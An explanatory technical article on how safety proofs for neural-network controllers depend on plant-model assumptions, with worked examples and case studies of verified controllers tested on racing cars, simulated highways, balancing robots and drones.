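# Plant model uncertainty and the sim-to-real gap in closed-loop safety guarantees

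## What does a closed-loop safety proof assume about the physical system?

A closed-loop safety proof is a mathematical argument that a controller keeps a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, out of danger. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The proof is about a plant model, not the plant itself. For a car, the model is a set of equations that predict how the car moves when the controller steers or brakes. Many controllers are now neural networks, which engineers train on examples or by trial and error instead of writing a control rule by hand. Such a network can do well in every test and still fail from a starting position that nobody tried. A proof covers every starting position in a stated range.

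But the proof applies to the equations, and the car may not follow them. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between behaviour in a model or simulator and behaviour on hardware. They usually encounter it as a loss of performance, but it also means that a safety proof may rest on a false premise.

### From sensor to plant and back

The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with its inputs, determines how it will move next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. A sensor measures the plant, and if the measurement is noisy or incomplete, an algorithm called a state estimator infers the state from the sensor readings. The controller network takes the state and computes a command. An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, turns the command into force or flow, the plant responds, and the sensor measures the result. The plant, sensors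 and controller form a closed loop because this cycle repeats.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, an adaptive cruise control used as a test problem in a yearly friendly competition between software tools that verify neural controllers. Every 0.1 seconds, a network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration. The tools must show that when the car ahead brakes suddenly, the distance stays safe for the next five seconds. Checking the network alone would not be enough, because each output changes the next input, so a small error can die out or build up as the loop repeats.

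In discrete time, with k counting the controller's ticks, the plant model has the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with u(k) = π(x(k)).

Here x is the state, u the command, π the controller and f the equations of the plant. The disturbance w stands for whatever f would otherwise leave out, such as a gust of wind. The proof assumes that w stays within a set W. This disturbance bound limits how far the plant may deviate in one step from the nominal model, which is the plant model with every disturbance and parameter error set to zero.

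One small example will serve throughout:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The state x is a single number, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The controller is a neural network that computes u = −0.5x on the range considered. (Two ReLU neurons are enough. A ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for negative ones, so −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) equals −0.5x.) In the nominal model a = 1 and w = 0, so x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) and the state halves at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. Later sections change one assumption of this example at a time.

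### Reachable sets and certificates

Suppose the vehicle starts somewhere between −1 and 1 and leaves its lane if |x| reaches 2, so the unsafe set is all states with |x| ≥ 2. The reachable set at step k contains all states the closed loop can be in at that step, over all allowed starts and disturbances. For the nominal example, it is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 after one step and from −0.25 to 0.25 after two. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as safe if the reachable set and the unsafe set (its "avoid states") share no states at any step up to a fixed horizon.

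In general, nobody can exactly compute the reachable set of a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and usually larger. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set. If it does overlap, the calculation does not show whether the true reachable set does too.

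The overlap can be entirely an artefact of the method. In the running example, the state lies between −1 and 1 and the command between −0.5 and 0.5, so bounding the two terms separately puts their sum between −1.5 and 1.5. That range is correct but three times too wide, because it ignores that the command always opposes the state. One more step gives −2.25 to 2.25, which overlaps the unsafe set even though the real sequence is shrinking towards zero. Much of the engineering in verification tools goes into tracking such dependencies, but it does not always succeed. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the competition's spacecraft-docking problem, simulated runs looked stable but the set computed by the tool CORA grew until it was useless, leaving the result as "unknown".

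A certificate is a function of the state whose properties, once checked, imply safety or stability, so there is no need to compute reachable sets or every trajectory. In the running example, V(x) = x² works. Under the nominal model, V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so a state that starts with V ≤ 1 can never reach the unsafe set, which begins at V = 4. This holds for all time, whereas a reachable-set calculation normally stops at its horizon. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that shows convergence to a resting point, and a barrier function is one that separates safe from unsafe states.

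Finding a certificate for a harder plant can be difficult. Checking one means showing that an inequality holds everywhere in a region, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a general-purpose network verifier can do this. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the expression in the inequality over a box of states. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the inequality holds, it splits the box and checks the pieces. For a Lyapunov function, the expression is V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), and the plant appears in it only as f.

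### The theorem is conditional

Written out in full, the result of either method has this form:

If the initial state x(0) lies in the allowed set, the controller applies u(k) = π(x(k)), and the plant obeys x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)) with w(k) in W at every step, then the system reaches no unsafe state within the period the proof covers.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about a certificate V that shrinks by at least a fraction κ at each step, apart from what the disturbance adds, which is at most v. If v ≤ κρ, a state that starts with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ forever, because the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The verifier can check the inequality for every state and disturbance in the box, but v is an input to the calculation, and somebody has to get it from the plant.

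Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain that a real system has the properties proved of the model if it fits the model, and that otherwise the proof guarantees nothing about it. They distinguish verification, which shows that the model is safe, from validation, which checks that the model is adequate for the system. In their example, a water tank has maximum level m, and a controller runs at least once every ε seconds, measures the level x, and may choose any net inflow up to (m − x)/ε. The model assumes that the level changes at exactly the chosen rate, so the tank never overflows. Mitsch and Platzer point out that this neglects the influence of the water level on the flow, and disturbances in the pipes. If the valve delivers 10% more than the controller commands, a controller that uses its whole allowance for the whole interval raises the level to x + 1.1(m − x), which is m +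 0.1(m − x), and the tank overflows even though the proof about the model is still correct.

A proof can allow for such a valve if the model includes the error and a limit on it. The limit is necessary because, as Mitsch and Platzer observe, no guarantee is possible if the real system might be arbitrarily far from the model.

The test problems in current use allow for very little uncertainty in the model. Of the 12 in the 2026 competition, only a simple model of a car has an explicit disturbance term, an error in its acceleration of at most 0.0001. A second problem, on aircraft, lets the pilot choose among several accelerations. The other ten fix the equations exactly and leave only the starting state uncertain. The single pendulum has zero friction and a gravitational constant of 1; the airplane has mass 1 and three moments of inertia all equal to 1. This is reasonable for a competition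 meant to show what the tools can do, but a "verified" result covers only those equations.

In the aircraft problem, changing one assumption about the pilot can change whether the system is verified as safe. Every second, a neural network advises the pilot to climb or descend to avoid an approaching aircraft. Some tools cannot handle the pilot's full range of responses, so the organisers allow them to assume either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With the same networks and starting conditions, including an initial vertical rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the encounter as safe under the first assumption and found a violation under the second.

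### Where a model can be wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the sources of mismatch between simulators and robots, grouping them into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Its examples also apply to the plant models used in proofs, and most of them undermine an assumption about a particular symbol in the theorem.

| Part of the model | A common assumption | What hardware does | Where it enters the premise |
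|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Mass, friction and inertia have known, fixed values | The values are hard to measure and change with time | The constants in f, such as a |
| Missing dynamics | Links are rigid, joints ideal, supply voltage constant | Links bend, joints have play, batteries sag under load | The form of f |
| Sensing | The controller receives the true state, or the state plus simple random noise | Noise depends on the state and on earlier noise; sensors drift | The x(k) that goes into π |
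| Timing | Each command arrives at its tick | Messages arrive late or disappear; control rates differ | The step from k to k+1 |
| Actuators | The commanded torque appears at once | Motors lag, have dead zones and hit current limits | u(k) |
| Environment | Ground is uniform, people move predictably | Friction varies, debris lies about, people react | W |

The first two rows differ in kind. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, attributing errors in simulated dynamics either to wrong parameters or to a missing mechanism. A proof can often handle a wrong parameter by replacing its value with a range. The effect of a missing mechanism, however, may depend on the system's history. Battery voltage, for instance, depends on load, temperature and age, so the error at one step depends on what happened many steps earlier. A disturbance set W can still cover such an error if the set is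 large enough for the worst case, but a large W makes the proof harder.

Assumptions about sensing can make up most of a proof's premise. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues verified networks that steer a racing car directly from laser range-finder readings. The model for such a controller must also describe what the laser will return from the walls.

The unsafe set is also a modelling decision, and a safety proof can go wrong if the engineer leaves out states that do damage. *Physical AI* gives an example of the same kind of error in a simulated assembly task, which counts an insertion as successful once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

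The premise requires only that the model allow everything the plant does, a relation known as conformance. The model need not match the plant exactly. But conformance must hold at every step, so the usual measures of model quality are a poor guide to it. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as the average mismatch between simulated and real transitions, taken over the states and actions that occur in reality. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) object in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that models fitted to minimise average prediction error describe a system well on average but put no bound on its deviations. In the running example, a model that predicts 999 steps perfectly and misses one by 1.5 has a mean error of 0.0015. If the miss comes at the first step, with the vehicle at x = 1, the vehicle ends that step at 0.5 + 1.5 = 2,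 outside the lane.

### Faulty proofs and wrong systems

When a system with a safety proof does something unsafe, the proof may contain a mistake. Somebody may have checked a certificate on a grid of points and missed a violation between them, or relied on software with a bug. Rechecking the mathematics can find and correct such errors, either by repeating the calculation with a second tool or by using a proof checker. Mitsch and Platzer rebuilt their method partly for this reason. An earlier version passed its formulas through unverified external simplification software, so they had to prove the results correct again afterwards. The newer version works entirely inside a theorem prover.

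If the model doesn't match the physical system, a safety proof can be correct while the system is unsafe. In the running example, if the real value of a is 1.6 instead of 1, the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 at each step, and a vehicle that starts at x = 1 is out of its lane at the eighth step. The theorem for a = 1 is still true, so only measurements of the vehicle can reveal the problem, not rechecking the proof with better software.

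The mismatch can also arise between the problem as written and the system a tool analyses. In the competition's benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. The tool immrax supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its team analysed each problem without the hold. The results may be sound for that continuous loop, which differs slightly from the one specified.

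### Certain, probable, and probable with confidence

Closed-loop guarantees depend on different assumptions about the disturbance w, but people often use the word "safe" for all of them.

If the disturbance w stays within a known bound at every step, the safety guarantee holds with certainty for any sequence of disturbances, even one an adversary picks. A single disturbance that exceeds the bound removes the guarantee.

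Some disturbances have no natural bound but do have a known probability distribution. Suppose w in the running example follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. From x = 1 the next state is 0.5 + w, so the vehicle leaves its lane if w is at least 1.5, or three standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.13%. (Leaving on the other side would take five standard deviations.) A proof can bound the probability of failure over a whole run, but it now assumes that the distribution is right, including its rarely observed tails.

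Often the distribution is unknown, and only a set of recorded runs is available. The guarantee is then that, with confidence 1 − δ over the data drawn, a new run will be safe with probability at least 1 − α. A coverage guarantee is the claim that a new trajectory lies in the computed sets with that probability. Lützow and colleagues derive results of this kind that hold for any distribution. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) expect verification research to move toward probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker but apply to larger systems and need fewer assumptions about the environment. They add that such guarantees may hold only for short durations.

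### How many runs without a failure

The simplest guarantee from samples needs no plant model. Run the system n times, independently and under the same conditions, and suppose that no run fails. If the true failure rate were above α, each run would succeed with probability below 1 − α, and all n would succeed with probability below (1 − α)ⁿ. So if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ,

then a clean record excludes a failure rate above α with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). For α = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 runs suffice: 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, while 0.95⁵⁸ is still 0.0510.

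Nuclear engineers use the same count of 59 runs. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) discusses it as a way to find a limit that 95% of simulated outcomes stay within, with 95% confidence. Allowing one failure raises the required number of runs to 93. Excluding a failure rate above 1% takes 299 runs without a failure at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

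The 95% confidence describes the test procedure. A controller that fails more than 5% of the time would pass a 59-run test less than 5% of the time, but this does not mean that a particular controller that passes has a 95% chance of being good. The engineer must also fix the number of runs beforehand. The starting states must come from the same distribution as in later use, so 59 runs from the middle of the lane provide no evidence about starts near its edge.

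For small α, excluding a failure rate above α at 95% confidence takes about 3/α runs without a failure, or about three million runs for a rate of one in a million. That many runs is usually infeasible on hardware but may be easy in a simulator. However, simulator runs bound the failure rate of the simulated plant, and applying that bound to the real plant requires the same assumption about f and w that the proof needed.

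## How have verified controllers fared outside the model they were verified on?

The most direct way to test a proof's premise is to run the verified controller on hardware, or on a simulator that other people wrote, and count the failures. Few teams have published such counts for neural controllers. The most detailed are from 2020, for a small racing car in a hallway.

### A racing car in a hallway

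Ivanov and colleagues used an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale autonomous racing platform. The car drives down a hallway at constant throttle and makes a right-angle turn into the next one. A neural network steers it using readings from a LiDAR, a laser range-finder that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions.

The plant model for the car's motion is a kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one wheel and assumes that the tyres do not slip. Its state consists of the car's position (two numbers), its speed v and its heading θ. For steering angle δ and throttle u,

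θ̇ = v·tan(δ)/l and v̇ = −c·v + c·m·(u − h),

where a dot means a rate of change, l = 0.45 m is the distance between the axles, and c, m and h are constants that the team fitted to the car. With the fitted values m = 0.2 and h = 4 and a throttle of 16, the speed stops rising at 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s. The network can steer by at most 15° either way, so the tightest turn has a radius of 0.45/tan 15°, or about 1.7 m. A turn that starts at the wrong moment is therefore hard to correct.

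The LiDAR model is purely geometric. A ray that leaves the car at an angle φ from the perpendicular to a wall at distance d gives a reading of d/cos φ. For a wall 0.75 m away and an angle of 45°, the reading is 1.06 m. If there is no wall within 5 m, the reading is 5 m. The equations have no term for noise or lost rays, so in the model every ray comes back from the first wall it meets.

A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, far more than the verification tools of the time could handle. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained twelve networks that use 21 rays, six with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable. They then applied Verisig, which rewrites a network as a system of differential equations with switching rules. Combining this system with the equations of the car and the LiDAR gives one large system whose reachable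 set an existing tool can over-approximate.

The team tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of either wall for seven seconds, from any start in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is long enough to reach top speed, take the turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. To keep the over-approximation small, the team cut the strip into slices 0.5 cm wide, or narrower if the proof failed. A slice took one to six hours on average, depending on the network. The tool verified ten of the twelve controllers. For the other two, both trained with DDPG, it had no result after ten hours on slices of 0.1 cm, which does not show that they are unsafe.

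The team then tested all twelve controllers on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each controller made ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with none covered. We calculated the totals in this table by adding up the published results for individual controllers.

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
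|---|---|---|
| Six verified, trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Four verified, trained with DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| All ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified, trained with DDPG | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Controllers verified to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls hit a wall in one run out of ten in the prepared hallway and in more than one out of three in the ordinary one. The team counted any run without a collision as safe, so these figures would miss a run that violated the verified property by passing 5 cm from the wall.

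### What 240 runs can show

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the prepared hallway that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour. Their results give little support for this, because the two unverified controllers did just as well there. In the unmodified hallway, one unverified controller was safe in eight of ten runs and the other in none, while the verified controllers ranged from none to nine.

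The training algorithm predicts which controllers are safe better than the proof does. The difficulty of the proof also tracks safety, but its effect can't be separated from that of the training algorithm in these data. In the unmodified hallway, the three controllers that needed slices of 0.2 cm were safe in 12 of 30 runs, compared with 52 of 70 for the seven that passed with 0.5 cm slices. The team suggests that a network that needs narrower slices is more sensitive to its inputs. But all three controllers that needed them had been trained with DDPG, and the only DDPG controller that passed with 0.5 cm slices was safe in two of ten runs.

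Ten runs per controller are too few to show that a controller scoring ten is more reliable than one scoring eight or nine. A score of nine out of ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate between about 55% and 99.7%. Even ten runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above 26%, by the formula for zero failures.

The fall from 90 to 64 safe runs is too large to be luck if the runs are independent. However, they come from only ten controllers, and two of these account for 16 of the drop of 26. The experiment is good evidence that a verified controller can fail badly in a hallway with reflections, but much weaker evidence of how often verified controllers in general would fail this way.

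### Lost rays

The crashes came from faulty LiDAR readings. When a ray meets a reflective surface, it can bounce away instead of returning to the sensor, which then gives the same reading as if nothing were in that direction. In the example above, the network would receive 5 m instead of 1.06 m. If a few neighbouring rays are lost this way, the network gets the same input as it would from an opening in the wall. The team attributes the crashes in the prepared hallway to the same fault, which the covers reduced but did not eliminate.

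An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the danger. When the team compared real scans from the stationary car with the model, more than 90% of the unreflected rays were within 5 cm of the prediction, but a lost ray can be wrong by almost 4 m. The same kind of fault would break the safety guarantee proved in the running example. If the vehicle is at x = 1 and the sensor reads −2, the controller commands +1 and the vehicle reaches x = 2, outside its lane, even though the plant follows its equation exactly.

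Once the team knew the cause, it could reproduce the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. The table compares four verified controllers.

| Controller | Safe in simulation with lost rays | Safe on the car, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
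| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The rates differ, but the controllers rank in the same order. A simulator could therefore have exposed the weak controllers before anyone drove the car, if someone had thought to simulate lost rays.

Fixing the problem was harder than reproducing it. Ivanov and colleagues tried both algorithms, varied the starting positions and added measurement noise, but could not train a network that tolerates lost rays. A proof that allowed for lost rays would also be much larger. Five of the 21 rays can be lost in 20,349 ways, and a tool that followed each combination separately would have to check that many cases at every reading, ten times a second.

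### A highway model and its simulator

A model can also disagree with a simulator, and then it is not obvious which one to correct. In 2025, the organisers of a case study for ABZ, a formal methods conference, published a written specification for a self-driving car on a highway, a simulator setup and trained networks. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) built a plant model from the specification and proved which accelerations keep the car from hitting another car in the same lane. Their theorem holds over unlimited time and for any reaction time up to a maximum T.

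For a car that follows another, the central condition compares where the two would stop. The proof assumes the worst, that the car ahead brakes with the greatest possible deceleration B_max while the following car can count only on a smaller one, B_min:

x_e + v_e²/(2B_min) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B_max).

Here x and v are position and speed, e marks the following car, o marks the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the following car brakes at 4 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s². The following car needs 50 m to stop and the car ahead needs 40 m, so the gap between their positions must exceed L by 10 m even if the following car reacts instantly. An acceleration is safe if the following car can hold it until the next decision, up to T seconds later, and still stop in time.

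This theorem covers a family of controllers. To apply it to a particular network, a verifier has to show that the network picks a safe action in every state that satisfies the condition. If the network fails this check, the team's verifier, NCubeV, can list all the regions where it picks an unsafe action.

Before they could run this check, Prebet and colleagues found that the supplied networks' actions did not match those in the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowered a target speed by one step of 5, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If a car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, "braking" reduced the target to 15, which was still above the car's speed, so the car accelerated. The theorem did not apply to such a network, so the team changed the setup and trained a new one.

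The new network, with two layers of 256 neurons, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in the standard simulation. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead made an emergency stop. All these runs began in states from which, according to the theorem, braking would have avoided a collision. NCubeV found 14,917 regions with unsafe actions, and simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes even with standard traffic.

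Prebet and colleagues trace the failure to how the simulator generates traffic. The other cars follow a formula developed to study congestion and rarely brake hard, so the network had few emergency stops to learn from. The simulator also appears to start its runs from a small part of the allowed states. When a monitor overrode unsafe actions, the crashes disappeared in both kinds of traffic, but the team had to relax the monitor's check on the surroundings because the simulator deviated from the model.

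The team then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs behind braking cars without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions with unsafe actions, and simulations from these regions produced 8,713 crashes behind braking cars. These results are compatible because the test runs exclude a failure rate above about 0.3% only for starts drawn in the same way as in the test, whereas NCubeV searches every allowed state. The 8,713 crashes do not give a failure rate, because those simulations started in regions already found to contain unsafe actions.

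Neither network passed verification, so none of these crashes contradicts a proof. But 221 other simulations seemed to contradict the theorem, because the car crashed even though it made an emergency stop from a state where the theorem guarantees that stopping is safe. The simulator's arithmetic caused these crashes. The simulator advances time in steps and moves each car at the speed it had when the step began, so a braking car travels too far by half its initial speed times the length of the step. At the original rate of 10 steps per second, a car that brakes from 30 m/s overshoots by 1.5 m and one that brakes from 20 m/s by 1 m, so a faster car behind a slower one loses half a metre of its gap. When the team raised the rate to 100 steps per second, such crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network itself had caused in those cases remained.

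The simulator was wrong about the time step, because real cars move continuously. For the other mismatches, it is less clear whether the model or the simulator was wrong. Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct throughout and blamed the simulator, but they ask whether they should have written a different model instead of changing the network's actions. They defend their choice by citing the written specification, and add that such a document may not always exist. Without one, a disagreement between a model and a simulator shows only that at least one of them is wrong about the road.

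### Verified controllers that worked on hardware

More recent hardware tests have mostly reported success. One used a small two-wheeled robot that has to keep itself upright. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a planning algorithm that was too slow for the robot's computer. They then found a Lyapunov function for the network in closed loop with a linear plant model. This proves that the modelled robot returns to rest from every state in a region.

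The model has no disturbance term, and it assumes a flat floor, wheels that never slip and gears without backlash (play between their teeth), though the real gears have backlash. Nevertheless, the network balanced the robot in two tasks, standing still and following a moving target, with five runs of 40 seconds each. When the robot stood still, its typical position error was 1.7 cm, compared with 2.8 cm for a standard linear controller.

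The network was also meant to keep the position, tilt and speeds within set limits, but did so only approximately. Detailleur and colleagues attribute the violations partly to the backlash. Their theorem covers stability and not the limits, so the violations don't contradict it, but they show that a mechanism left out of the model can weaken one property while leaving another intact. The sample is small, and every run began inside the proved region. A controller that fails one run in five on average would still complete five runs without a failure about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

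Two studies from 2026 tested controllers with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof for every state. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained networks for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone. Their method starts with a small region of starting states and simulates the network from random points in it, with random disturbances. It adds any failed run to the training set and resumes training. Once enough runs succeed, it enlarges the region and repeats. It produces a network and a region of starting states from which the probability of failure is below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence.

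The final regions were 6.14 times as large by volume as those of mathematically certified controllers for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. The drone's figure is so much higher because volume grows quickly with the number of state variables, and the drone has twelve while the cart has four. Both figures amount to widening the region by about 57% per variable.

Curcio and colleagues put only certified or statistically verified controllers on the real machines. They report that their final networks transferred well, even under strong disturbances, and outperformed the alternatives. These included networks from the first stage of training. Although those networks had passed the same kind of check on the small initial region, the comparison led Curcio and colleagues to conclude that a larger region is essential for success on hardware. A larger region probably helps because it still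 contains the states that model errors push the real machine into and that the simulated one never reached.

The same group repeated the exercise with much smaller networks. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons so that the network fits on a microcontroller. The team trained small networks from the start because compressing a large one after verification would invalidate its guarantee. During training, they added random errors to the sensor readings (standard deviation 5%) and the commands (1%). The networks then controlled the real cart and drone without further training. The model used in training therefore already included some error, unlike the exact equations in the proof for the F1/10 car.

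A clean safety record is not always due to the learned controller. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, also worked with an F1/10 car, but they computed reachable sets while it was driving. Twenty times a second, a program over-approximated the set of positions the car could reach within the next second if the current command stayed the same. If that set touched a wall or an obstacle, a backup controller took over.

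The car had no collisions in 80 hardware runs and 93 in 1,440 simulated runs on a course with six traffic cones. The two figures are hard to compare because the real track had no obstacles. It was also much narrower than the simulated one, so the program predicted a collision most of the time. In simulation without cones at 1 m/s, one of the learned controllers drove 95% of the time. On the real car at that speed, it drove between 14% and 18% of the time, and the backup controller drove the rest. Nobody had verified the backup controller either. The 80 runs covered 16 combinations of controller, speed and computing time, with five runs each, which is too few to show much about any one combination.

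Musau and colleagues could eliminate most of the simulated collisions by looking more than one second ahead. They had chosen the one-second horizon based on how long the car needed to stop, but the simulator's friction was quite different from the hardware's, so a horizon that suited the real car was too short for the simulated one.

Some teams try to correct the model during operation. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a Crazyflie, a 38 g drone. A controller based on a barrier function has to keep the drone at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. A network uses about the last 60 seconds of flight to learn how the drone's actual motion differs from the model's predictions. Noise in the estimated position and speed carries over into these corrections, so this kind of system needs good sensors both to correct its model and to control the drone.

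### Missing failures

Few studies other than the F1/10 study count crashes for controllers with a finished proof. This would be likely even if such controllers failed often, because few verified networks ever run on hardware. Those that do usually run in a laboratory that suits the model, from starting states inside the proved region. A team whose robot falls over can refit the model and try again before writing the paper, and a demonstration that never works may not lead to a paper.

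The lack of reported failures is therefore not evidence that proofs hold on hardware. Suppose twenty teams each test a verified controller in ten runs, and each run has a 10% chance of failure. About seven teams will see no failures, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. If only those seven publish, readers will find 70 failure-free runs. The formula for clean records would then seem to exclude any failure rate above about 4%, although the true rate is 10%.

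## How do disturbances and uncertain parameters enter the proof?

The proof for the balancing robot used a model with no disturbance. Including a bounded disturbance adds one operation per step to a reachable-set calculation, or one variable to the inequality that a certificate must satisfy. The proof must then hold for the worst sequence of disturbances within the bound.

### Pushing a set through the loop

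A robust reachability tool starts with the set of allowed starting states and does the following at each tick:

1. It encloses the network's output over the current set, by computing bounds that hold for every state in it.
2. It pushes the states and these outputs through the nominal equations together.
3. It adds the disturbance set W, so that every point of the result moves by every allowed w.
4. It compares the new set with the unsafe set, then returns to the first operation.

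In the running example, |w| ≤ 0.1 and the state starts between −1 and 1. Bounding the state and the command separately would triple the width of the set, as in the first section. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, avoids much of this widening by computing bounds that are linear functions of the state. For this network, u lies between −0.75x − 0.25 and −0.75x + 0.25 for every x in the starting set. Adding x puts the sum between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. Over the starting set, this gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5, which is exact. Adding the disturbance set W widens it to ±0.6.

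Many tools store these sets as zonotopes, each consisting of a centre plus a bounded combination of fixed vectors. A tool adds W by appending W's vectors to the zonotope's list. The list grows at every step, so the tool occasionally replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one with fewer vectors.

The table gives the largest possible |x| in the running example. In the last column, a can take any value from 0.9 to 1.1.

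| Step | No disturbance | \|w\| ≤ 0.1 | \|w\| ≤ 0.1 and uncertain a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.412 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The states reachable after one step all lie inside the starting set. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle never leaves the range from −1 to 1. A set is invariant if the closed loop cannot leave it under any allowed disturbance. The smallest invariant interval around zero has half-width r, where r = 0.5r + 0.1, so r = 0.2. When a is uncertain, the closed loop multiplies the state by a number between 0.4 and 0.6, and the worst case gives r = 0.6r + 0.1, so r = 0.25.

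An engineer could also count the error in a as part of the disturbance. For |x| ≤ 1, this error moves the vehicle by at most 0.1 per step, which doubles the disturbance bound to 0.2 and gives r = 0.4. This is correct but conservative, because it assumes the largest effect everywhere, even near the centre of the lane, where the effect is almost zero.

### Fixed unknowns and fresh disturbances

The calculation above allows *a* to change at every step, but a vehicle's mass or wheel alignment stays the same throughout a run, even if nobody knows its exact value. Treating a fixed unknown as a new disturbance at each step is sound, because the proof covers constant sequences. But the proof also covers many sequences that cannot happen, and it may fail because of them.

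Letting a and w change at every step does not loosen the bound in the running example, because the worst sequence is constant. With a = 1.1 and w = 0.1 at every step, the vehicle approaches 0.25. Now suppose that a = 1 and the controller overshoots, with u = −1.5x. The closed loop multiplies the state by −0.5, and disturbances that alternate in sign can drive the vehicle towards 0.2, as before. A steady disturbance of 0.1, such as a constant crosswind, takes a vehicle from the centre of the lane to 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075, and never beyond 0.1. A proof that lets the crosswind change at every step therefore gives a bound twice as large as necessary.

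For other plants, the proof fails altogether. Consider a plant with two state variables and an unknown parameter p between 0 and 1:

x₁(k+1) = 1.9·p·x₂(k) and x₂(k+1) = 1.9·(1 − p)·x₁(k).

If p is fixed, two steps multiply each variable by 3.61·p(1 − p), which is at most 0.9025, so the state decays to zero. But if p alternates between 0 and 1, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 1.9) and then (3.61, 0), and it keeps growing. A proof that allows p to change at every step therefore cannot show that the plant is stable, even if p is actually fixed.

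To avoid this problem, a tool has to treat p as the same number at every step. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving each uncertain factor an identifier that it keeps throughout the calculation. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of factors, which ordinary zonotopes do not, so they can represent curved sets. In the paper's example, a car with an unknown but fixed turning rate drives along a circular arc, and its possible positions at a given time form a curved band. An ordinary zonotope containing that band would also have to include the space on its hollow side.

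In another of their examples, they add a square to a copy of itself, rotated by 45° and enlarged. The result has an area of 20 if the calculation adds each point to its own image, but 28 if it doesn't keep track of which image belongs to which point. This kind of overestimate can occur at every step.

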